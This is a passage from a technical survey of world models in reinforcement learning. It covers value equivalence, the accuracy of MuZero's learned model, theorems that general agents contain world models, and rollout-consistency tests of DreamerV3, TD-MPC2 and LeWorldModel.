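Each pair of a policy and a function adds one such equation per state. Adding a policy or a function can therefore rule models out but can never let new ones in, and the true model satisfies every equation. An addition has no effect if the existing equations already imply the new ones, as happens when the new function is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions that are independent in this sense, Grimm and colleagues prove that the space of acceptable transition models has dimension at most

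$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right).$$

For example, an environment with 10 states and 2 actions has 200 transition probabilities. Two policies and five functions leave at most 100 free dimensions. Two policies and ten functions leave none, so only the true model remains. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) restates that, for this to happen, the functions must form a basis for all functions of the state, and there must be as many independent policies as actions. An agent can ignore part of its environment only while it needs fewer functions or policies than this.

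The model that best fits the observed transitions may not be the best one for planning. Suppose a state leads back to itself half the time, to a second state half the time and never to a third. A limited model has one adjustable number, the probability of staying put, and splits the remainder equally between the other two states. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets that number to 0.5, which leaves 0.25 for the second state. If only the second state has any value, the model's estimate of the next state's expected value is half what it should be. Setting the number to 0 would correct this estimate by giving the second state its true probability of 0.5, although the model would then underestimate how often the state leads back to itself. This example is a simple case of a construction that Grimm and colleagues use in one of their proofs.

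They also compared the two kinds of training on three simple tasks: moving between four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They gathered data with random actions, fitted a model with one of the methods, used the model to find a policy and scored that policy in the real environment. They repeated this with different limits on the model's capacity. The value-equivalent models gave better policies throughout, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited.

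*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) constructs an extreme case of the opposite problem, using a world model written as program code. The model's predictions were accurate to within $10^{-9}$ everywhere an acceptance test covered, but planning with it earned almost none of the attainable return because the code omitted a rule that applied only in a small region. The case is only weak evidence for training on value, though, because a test that covered that region would have revealed the fault as an ordinary prediction error.

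### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

The original definition does not specify which functions a model should predict accurately. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function of the state, the model must also predict functions unrelated to reward, such as the brightness of the background.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed that choice by using only value functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

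$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

This class can contain many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. Suppose a video plays behind the CartPole and never affects the reward. No policy's value depends on the video, so a model can predict any sequence of frames and remain in the class.

Models in the class can also be wrong about things that seem more relevant. In a random version of the four-rooms task, Grimm and colleagues examined a proper value-equivalent model in which the agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow. The errors canceled out, so every policy still had its correct value, even though the model would have scored very poorly on a test of rollout accuracy.

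If a model gives every policy its true value, planning with it is safe because the policy that is best in the model is also best in reality. The model only needs to be right about the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, because at least one of them is optimal. But leaving out even one deterministic policy can break this guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and a planner would then choose a worse one.

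There are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ deterministic policies, which is 1,024 for 10 states and 2 actions. With 100 states and 2 actions, there are more than $10^{30}$, too many for any agent to check one by one.

MuZero's training covers far fewer. Grimm and colleagues analyse a simplified version of its loss, $\ell^\mu$, which adds up the squared errors in reward and value over a rollout of $K$ steps. Under a smoothness assumption, they show that

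$$C\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[\ell^\mu(S_t)\right] \geq \left\|v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi\right\|_{d_\pi}^2.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that gathers the data, $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states it visits, and $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence for $\pi$, so reducing MuZero's loss puts a tighter limit on that error. This is a plausible reason why MuZero works without reconstructing observations. But the result applies to a single policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy.

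Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing some of the agent's past policies and training the model to predict their values too. This produced a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of training.

### Merging two states

An example shows what can go wrong when a model is accurate for too few policies. An action leads to state L or state R with probability 1/2 each. In either state, the agent can stay or leave. Staying gives a reward of 0 in L and 10 in R, and leaving gives 4 in both.

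Suppose a model merges L and R into one state, where staying gives a reward of 5 and leaving gives 4. Before the agent knows which state it will land in, the true expected reward is $(0 + 10)/2 = 5$ for always staying and 4 for always leaving, so the model is exact for both policies. But it cannot represent the other two deterministic policies, which stay in one state and leave in the other.

| Policy | Real expected return | Return in the merged model |
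|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 5 | 5 |
| Always leave | 4 | 4 |
| Leave in L, stay in R | 7 | Cannot be expressed |
| Stay in L, leave in R | 2 | Cannot be expressed |

The best policy in the real environment leaves in L and stays in R, and it earns 7 on average. In the model, no policy earns more than 5. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 6 at the start, a planner using this model would take it and earn 1 less on average than the best policy.

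The data can make matters worse. Suppose it comes from the best policy, which stays only in R. The merged model then learns that staying gives a reward of 10 and leaving gives 4. Each happens half the time, so the model correctly values the policy at 7. But a planner using this model would choose always to stay, expecting to average 10 and actually averaging 5. The agent would therefore do worse by planning with the model than by copying the policy that gathered the data.

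Value equivalence does not justify merging L and R here, because the difference between them affects the best achievable return. But an agent often can't tell which differences matter until it has found a good policy, and it is using the model to look for one.

Some training losses are lower for the merged model than for the correct one. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies the family of losses that includes MuZero's. When the model is random, these losses compare a value sampled from the model with a value sampled from the environment. Under the policy that always stays, the correct model predicts 0 or 10 at random, and the real outcome is independently 0 or 10, so the squared error is 0 half the time and 100 half the time, for an average of 50. The merged model always predicts 5, so its squared error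 is always 25.

Voelcker and colleagues show that the excess is the variance of the model's predictions, which is 25 in this example. They propose subtracting an estimate of this variance from the loss, which would leave the two models tied. The corrected loss still only makes values right on average over the states where the agent might land. Planning requires the value of each state separately, so they recommend learning these values with an ordinary value loss on real states.

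In the same work, Voelcker and colleagues also support this position by proving that a deterministic model can be enough for value equivalence one step ahead, even when the environment is random. MuZero's latent dynamics are deterministic, so its forecast has to combine L and R into one latent state. Its encoder can still distinguish them once the agent arrives and observes where it is, and the agent then plans again. Combining them therefore mainly harms decisions the agent makes before it arrives, like the choice of the certain 6. In experiments, random models still did better than deterministic ones in some environments.

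### What follows for larger agents

On this view, a model should be judged by whether it gives the right values to the policies that the agent might consider. Suppose a probe finds that a 400-million-parameter agent encodes the colour of the floor less accurately than a 12-million-parameter one. If floor colour never affects the reward, this is no evidence that the larger agent has a worse model. Similarly, a fall in RoboJEPA's prediction error isn't necessarily an improvement, because that error counts every visual feature, whether or not it matters for the task.

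The argument from limited capacity seems strongest for small models, where Grimm and colleagues found the largest advantage. A model with spare capacity could represent the floor colour without losing anything useful. Supporters can reply that a real environment always contains more detail than any model can hold, so even a very large model must omit some of it.

Greater ability may also make more of the environment relevant. An agent that only balances a pole can ignore the floor, but it has to model the floor tiles if it might later have to sort them by colour. Under the theory of value equivalence, more tasks mean more value functions to get right, so the class of acceptable models shrinks. The theory doesn't determine how much of the state a network must learn in practice to predict reward.

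### Testing MuZero on unfamiliar policies

In 2023, He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's training produces a value-equivalent model. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout, each with a different random seed. Training lasted 100,000 steps for Cart Pole, a million for Lunar Lander and 500,000 for Breakout, and the team saved the networks at intervals.

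They measured error in value over a limited number of steps. Starting from a real state, they compared the sum of discounted rewards that a sequence of actions would really earn with the sum that the model predicted for the same actions. The measurement did not use the value network, so the errors come from the encoder, the latent dynamics and the reward predictions.

The predictions were almost perfect over short horizons for the policy that had gathered the data. The error grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was 10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

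He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 at each state) and every sequence of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted value. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

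Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would try, so accuracy on them might not matter. The team therefore also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This matters for planning because the agent cannot find a better policy by planning with a model that does not predict a higher reward for it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps were too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

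To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with the learned model and then with the true environment. They replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts, so any benefit from search had to come from the model. They also ran each search with and without the policy prior, the policy network's initial guess at good actions.

Without the prior, searching with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much worse than searching with the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, searching with the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching with the true environment did. In Breakout, searching with the learned model never beat the policy network.

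The prior has this effect because of how the search selects actions. At each point in the tree, it takes the action that maximises

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $\pi_\theta$ is the prior, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried relatively rarely. Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a latent state. An action with a prior of 90% that has had 80 of those visits gets a bonus of about 0.14. An action with a prior of 1% that the search has never tried gets about 0.13. If their estimated values are equal, the search picks the first action again. If four actions each had a prior of 25%, the untried action's bonus would be about 3.1, and the search would try it almost at once.

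The policy network learns to copy the agent's own behaviour, so the prior keeps the search close to actions that are common in the training data, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps and found that the prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and that the model's errors along the searched paths were smaller than with a uniform prior. The prior had already made search faster in AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which plans with the true rules of the game. MuZero plans with a learned model, so the prior also reduces the effect of the model's errors on planning.

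These results are evidence against the claim that MuZero's loss produces a value-equivalent model. They don't refute the principle, since an agent could still plan optimally with a model that met the condition for all deterministic policies. The study used simple, fully observable environments. It varied the length of training but not the size of the network, so a larger model might generalise better to unfamiliar policies. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to agents with additional losses, and suggest that reconstructing observations or matching predicted latent states to encoded ones might help when data is scarce.

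### Later evidence on MuZero's model

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, came to a similar conclusion about accuracy but a more favourable one about planning. They trained MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder and, for the Atari games, a loss that aligned predicted latent states with encoded ones.

The decoded predictions got worse over longer rollouts, especially in the Atari games once a rollout passed the five steps used in training. Errors were also generally larger on positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered. This agrees with what He and colleagues found. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects for many of these errors and keeps the agent playing well, although very large search trees can weaken its play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly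 describes MuZero's model as possibly excellent for the current policy but less reliable for very different ones.

Adding the decoder had little consistent effect on performance. In Breakout, the average score was 359 with the decoder and 383 without it, and in Pong the scores were almost the same. In Ms. Pacman, the score rose from 3,733 to 4,529 with the decoder. In Go, the agent with the decoder had an Elo rating (a measure of relative playing strength) of 1,089, compared with 1,000 without it. These results suggest that MuZero can score about as well without reconstruction, as the value-equivalence position predicts. They don't show whether reconstruction improves MuZero's evaluation of unfamiliar policies, as He and colleagues suggested.

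In Breakout, the agent scored well although the decoder could not draw the ball, even from a latent state that the encoder had just computed from the real screen. The agent probably had some information about the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error, and the latent state might contain its position in a form that the decoder never learned to use.

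*VPFlow* (2026) builds on value equivalence with a method for reaching goals using a fixed dataset, in which a predicted state only has to have the same value as the true one for the goal in question. If positions three metres to the left and right of a robot's goal have the same value, the model may predict either, even though they call for opposite movements. VPFlow also penalises its policy for straying far from the behaviour in the dataset. This has a similar effect to MuZero's prior, keeping the agent near actions for which the model has data.

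## The case that broadly capable agents must have accurate models

If every new task adds values that a model has to get right, the model of an agent with enough tasks can be wrong about very little. A third position is that broadly capable agents must have accurate models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does reasonably well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never built one in. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

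The newer theorem challenges an old view in robotics. Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without an internal representation of it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains an earlier theorem about agents that cope with many changes to their environment. The newer theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal.

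### The assumptions and the error bound

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic and takes the history so far and a goal as inputs. There is no reward function. A world model here means an estimate $\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$ of each transition probability, with a bound on its error.

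The simplest goal is a set of states, or of states paired with actions, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined into sequences with a fixed order, and sequences can be joined by "or", so that the agent needs to complete only one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To do well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to work.

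The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It needs a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible policy, for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$:

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \geq (1 - \delta)\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem states that such a policy determines a model whose error satisfies

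$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for every transition, where $P$ is its true probability. Some values of this bound are:

| True probability $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error, depth 11 | Largest error, depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

At depth 11 the theorem guarantees very little, since an agent could treat a probability of 0.2 as nearly zero. At depth 101 the estimate is useful. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate, but an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ would need depth 901 to match the 0.06 in the first row. In the last row, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about an event that happens once in a hundred tries. Richens and colleagues accept this, and expect agents with limited skill or short horizons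 to learn only the more common transitions.

The bound also applies only to single steps, so the theorem doesn't directly guarantee high rollout accuracy.

### Recovering a probability from a choice

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot is trying a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. It must do one of two things:

- move left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times
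- move right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times

The robot's first move shows which alternative it has chosen. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, so the best achievable probabilities are easy to calculate.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
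| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at $k = 3$. Dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3, which is correct. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes narrow this range. Each push adds two sub-goals (reach the door and push, then get the specified result) and the first move adds one, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

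Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The procedure uses only the robot's choices, so the result holds for any architecture or training method.

The agent doesn't need to be good at every goal of depth $n$, because the proof uses only about $n$ of them for each transition, but the total is still large. *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, which Richens co-authored, puts it at $n$ times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 100, that is 200,000 goals.

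### Agents that look one step ahead

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal without its policy providing any information about the transition probabilities.

If pushing and pulling the door are equally likely to open it, always pushing is optimal whether both work 10% of the time or 90% of the time. An observer who sees only the choice to push therefore can't tell these environments apart. The agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely each outcome is. The probabilities start to matter with longer goals, because the agent must weigh the chance of one outcome against the chance of another.

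### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then applied a simpler version of the procedure, which uses easier goals but has a weaker guarantee.

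The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agent's average failure rate was low, which suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary in practice.

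However, these agents already had explicit world models. They estimated the transition probabilities from their data and planned with them, and the procedure used only the resulting choices. This probably explains why depths beyond 100 made so little difference. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, the agent sees each pair about 100 times. If a transition has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average. That is roughly the error in the bottom right of the table, so the procedure seems to have recovered the agent's own model, including its errors. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but it provides no evidence that an agent trained without a model would develop one. The argument relies on the proof for that claim.

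### How demanding the goals are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin for its first move always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent needs competence only at goals with two alternatives, each a single sequence, such as "the door opens on the next three pushes, or it stays shut on the next eight". The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

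The same work shows that the goals in the proof require skill only in the robot's first move, when it has to work out which of two outcomes is more likely. The goals have no time limit, and the robot will eventually get back to the door even if it wanders at random, so after the first move, random wandering is as good as any plan.

This matters even more when the agent can't see the true state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds in that case, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent could achieve such a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false.

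The theorem uses "general" in an unusual sense, because the agent must be good at something close to betting on how often a given transition will happen. A household robot could cook, clean and carry without facing such a bet for most of the transitions in the house. The theorem isn't circular, since it assumes success at goals and nothing about what the agent knows, but its premise is closer to its conclusion than the phrase "multi-step goals" suggests.

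*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents seldom meet the premise throughout an environment. They are typically close to optimal only around critical transitions, such as a bottleneck that many routes pass through. If an agent falls short on some of the goals, one can construct a different model under which the same policy would still perform acceptably, so the policy is no longer enough to identify every transition. The paper instead proposes a guarantee for the critical transitions alone. This would be a weaker result but perhaps a more useful one, because errors in those transitions do the most damage.

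In a related approach, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much information about the transition probabilities an agent needs to earn a given reward, starting from complete ignorance of them. This approach does not require a model of any particular form.

### Recovering a model from values

The newer *Inverting the Bellman Equation* weakens the requirement on goals by using the agent's Q-values as well as its choices. Richens and colleagues use only the choices. The Q-value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the return the agent expects for goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Many agents without a world model learn a network that outputs Q-values.

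If the Q-values are exact, they satisfy

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\right],$$

where $V(s',g)$ is the value of the next state for that goal. Q-learning takes the environment as given and looks for Q-values that fit this equation. The inverse method, P-learning, holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the equation holds. It needs to know the reward function for each goal.

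Each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown probabilities, much as each value function does in the theory of value equivalence. In a finite environment with random transitions, a set of as many goals as there are states is enough to determine the model for almost any choice of rewards. If an action can lead to only a few known states, correspondingly fewer goals are enough.

In a deterministic environment, the Q-values for one goal are enough to determine the transitions, again for almost any reward. The exceptions include some ordinary rewards, such as one given only at the exit of a maze. Two squares equally far from the exit then have the same value, so the Q-values can't show which of them an action leads to. Adding a small random reward to every square breaks such ties. With random transitions, a single reward is not enough in general. For any number of states from four upwards,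 the paper constructs environments whose transitions remain undetermined even given the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor.

An agent's Q-values can also contain information that its choices don't. Suppose the agent cares only about the next step, so that $\gamma = 0$, and each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state. Then $Q(s,a,g)$ is the probability of reaching that state, so the Q-values across all goals contain the entire model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the model.

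The team tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained agents on four goals, each with a reward for bringing the fingertip close to a certain point. The learned Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This is plausibly because P-learning depends on how values change from one state to the next, which a network can get right even if its overall level of value is wrong.

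They then used frozen-model retraining, in which a new policy trains entirely inside a fixed model and is then scored in the real environment. The new policies were close to optimal at three unfamiliar goals: a more distant point, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular velocity. None of the original rewards had depended directly on velocity.

Unlike most tests of reward-trained agents, this experiment also varied network size. Across Q-networks of different widths and depths, higher return was associated with lower error in the extracted model (rank correlation −0.98), and larger networks generally did better on both. None of the agents had a latent dynamics network, and the experiment used one small, deterministic, fully observed environment. The result therefore supports a link between size and implicit knowledge, but not a claim about DreamerV3's imagined rollouts.

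A further test used MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent trained on goals about position and another on goals about velocity. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The team take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models evidently share most of their errors, and the extraction method could have introduced some of them.

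### One task, and the explicit world model

A high score on one task generally meets neither set of conditions. DreamerV3's CartPole agent has a single reward and no input for a goal, so nobody can ask it to choose between "at most three" and "more than three". The TD-MPC2 agent trained on 80 tasks comes closer, but its task vector identifies tasks from a fixed list, which is very different from specifying the goals in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't let us infer a more accurate model from a rise in return with model size, like the one Hafner and colleagues report. A larger agent succeeding at a wider range of goals, or at deeper ones, would support that inference.

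Even an agent that met the conditions could have an inaccurate world-model component. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, and make no claim about how the agent uses it. Suppose a DreamerV3-style agent accepts goals and meets the theorem's conditions, and someone replaces its trained dynamics predictor, $p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$, with random numbers. The agent acts from its memory and its encoder's output, so its behaviour does not change. The theorem still applies and the recovery procedure returns the same accurate transition probabilities, but every imagined rollout is now useless.

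In a less artificial case, the latent dynamics might have been good enough to train the actor early on, then become inaccurate in situations the actor has since learned to handle from other experience. The knowledge would be in the actor and the critic, and training the critic on real rewards would help maintain it. Finding that an agent earns high returns while its rollouts drift would not contradict the theorem, because the finding and the theorem concern different parts of the agent.

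The separation is less complete in agents that plan as they act. TD-MPC2 and MuZero use their latent dynamics to choose each action, so large errors in the dynamics can change their behaviour. But a good value network or policy prior can make up for a poor model, as the prior does in MuZero's search. Attributing the recovered knowledge to the latent dynamics would require testing the dynamics directly or altering them to see how the agent's choices change.

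Conversely, an agent might have an accurate explicit model but a planner that uses it badly. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure could then underestimate what the agent has learned, whereas a probe of its internal states might detect that knowledge.

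## The case that successful agents can have inaccurate world models

An agent could earn high returns with a poor world model if most of its knowledge is in its policy and value networks. On a fourth view, this is often true of successful agents, so a good score is weak evidence of an accurate model. The main evidence comes from two groups who examined trained agents' world models on their own. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared the models' rollouts with what actually happened in three simple physics tasks. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained new policies inside the models of five Atari agents. In both studies, most of the models were much worse than the agents' scores suggested.

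### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider consider environments without randomness, where the next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is $s$, and let $\hat{f}$ be the latent dynamics. They call the world model faithful if

$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and actions } a,$$

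and if $r$ never gives two different states the same latent state.

Suppose the pole in CartPole is hanging down and the agent pushes the cart to the right. One could encode the scene before the push and use the latent dynamics to predict the effect, or encode the scene after the push. In a faithful model, both methods give the same latent state. If they agree for every state and action, they also agree over a rollout of any length, because each step starts from a correct latent state.

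Even a collapsed encoder satisfies the equation if the latent dynamics always output the same vector too, so faithfulness also requires the encoder to keep different states apart. This requirement makes faithfulness much stricter than value equivalence, because a faithful model has to keep information that never affects reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose this standard so that one model could serve any task defined on the same state. Someone who thinks an agent needs only what affects reward would reject it in general. In CartPole the disagreement hardly matters, because an agent needs both positions and velocities to swing the pole up and keep it balanced.

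### Calculating latent rollout consistency

To calculate LRC at a horizon of $H$ steps, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a rollout at the beginning of each test episode and feed in the recorded actions. Let $z_{e,H}^{(j)}$ be the value of latent coordinate $j$ that the encoder infers at step $H$ of episode $e$. Let $\hat{z}_{e,H}^{(j)}$ be the value that the rollout predicts, and $\bar{z}_H^{(j)}$ the average of the inferred values across episodes. The score for one coordinate is

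$$R_j^2(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \left(z_{e,H}^{(j)} - \hat{z}_{e,H}^{(j)}\right)^2}{\sum_e \left(z_{e,H}^{(j)} - \bar{z}_H^{(j)}\right)^2}.$$

They then average these scores, weighting each coordinate by its denominator, which measures how much the coordinate varies between episodes. The weights cancel the individual denominators and leave a single fraction:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \sum_e \left(z_{e,H}^{(j)} - \hat{z}_{e,H}^{(j)}\right)^2}{\sum_j \sum_e \left(z_{e,H}^{(j)} - \bar{z}_H^{(j)}\right)^2}.$$

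A perfect rollout scores 100%, always guessing the average scores 0%, and anything worse scores below zero. DreamerV3's dynamics predictor is random, so the team averaged 500 of its rollouts from the same starting point before making the comparison.

LRC measures how well a model predicts whatever its encoder has kept. Suppose a latent state has two coordinates, the floor's colour and the pole's velocity. The colour is constant within an episode, so the model predicts it perfectly, and it accounts for 90% of the variation between episodes. If the model's velocity predictions are no better than guessing the average, LRC is still $1 - 10/100 = 90\%$. If the encoder drops velocity, LRC rises to 100%, even though the model has become worse. A latent state that has collapsed almost completely can get a perfect score in the same way.

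### Three agents on three control tasks

The team trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on the CartPole, Pendulum and Reacher tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright by applying torque at its hinge. In Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to touch a small target. The team trained each method on each task from either the true state variables or camera images, with four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

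DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned online for up to a million steps. LeWorldModel learned from 2,000 recorded episodes, half generated by random actions and half by a trained TD-MPC2 agent. LeWorldModel has no policy, so the team added a planner that decoded each predicted latent state into physical quantities and ranked rollouts higher if they stayed close to the goal.

The CartPole results below include a third condition, in which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities alongside the images. Velocity error is a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. An error of 100% means that the probe predicted velocity from the latent state no better than the control did.

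| Model | Input | LRC at 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and true velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images and true velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
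| LeWorldModel | Images and true velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |

Given the true state as input, all three did well at the task, with returns of 871 for DreamerV3, 878 for TD-MPC2 and 757 for LeWorldModel. Given images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still solved it, although TD-MPC2's rollouts lost most of their accuracy within ten steps. LeWorldModel's return fell to 151, even though its LRC at ten steps was far higher than TD-MPC2's.

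Comparing the models' LRC scores requires some care because each score is relative to the model's own encoder. Also, half of LeWorldModel's training data consisted of random actions like those in the test episodes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had mostly trained on their own behaviour. But both scored above 95% on the same test when they learned from the true state, so unfamiliar actions are unlikely to be the whole reason for their low scores with images.

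Across the three tasks, probes recovered positions well, with errors of 0–7% in most conditions. Velocity errors were 3–22% and consistently larger for models trained on images. In CartPole, velocity predictions were worst when the cart or pole was moving fast, which is when a small error most affects the next step.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment's dynamics. This fits the models trained on images much better than those trained on the true state, for which it seems too strong. On CartPole, LeWorldModel trained on the true state had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps, a velocity error below 1% and a return of 757, and its planner had only the model to rely on.

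### Adding velocity and scrambling the state

An obvious possible cause of the errors in the models trained on images is missing velocity information. When the team cut the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%. They then retrained the models with the true velocities of the cart and pole as an extra input to the encoder. During a rollout, the models received no further velocities and had to predict the motion.

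For TD-MPC2 with three frames, this raised LRC at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but barely changed return, which is probably the study's clearest evidence for the position. LeWorldModel's return rose only from 151 to 178, far below its 757 with the true state. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which the team measured accuracy, so good predictions over that range may not be enough for a planner with no value network.

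DreamerV3 did worse on both LRC and return with the extra input. Its velocity error barely fell, so the information seems not to have reached the latent state in a usable form. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the cause could be that the encoder receives the velocity but the dynamics predictor doesn't.

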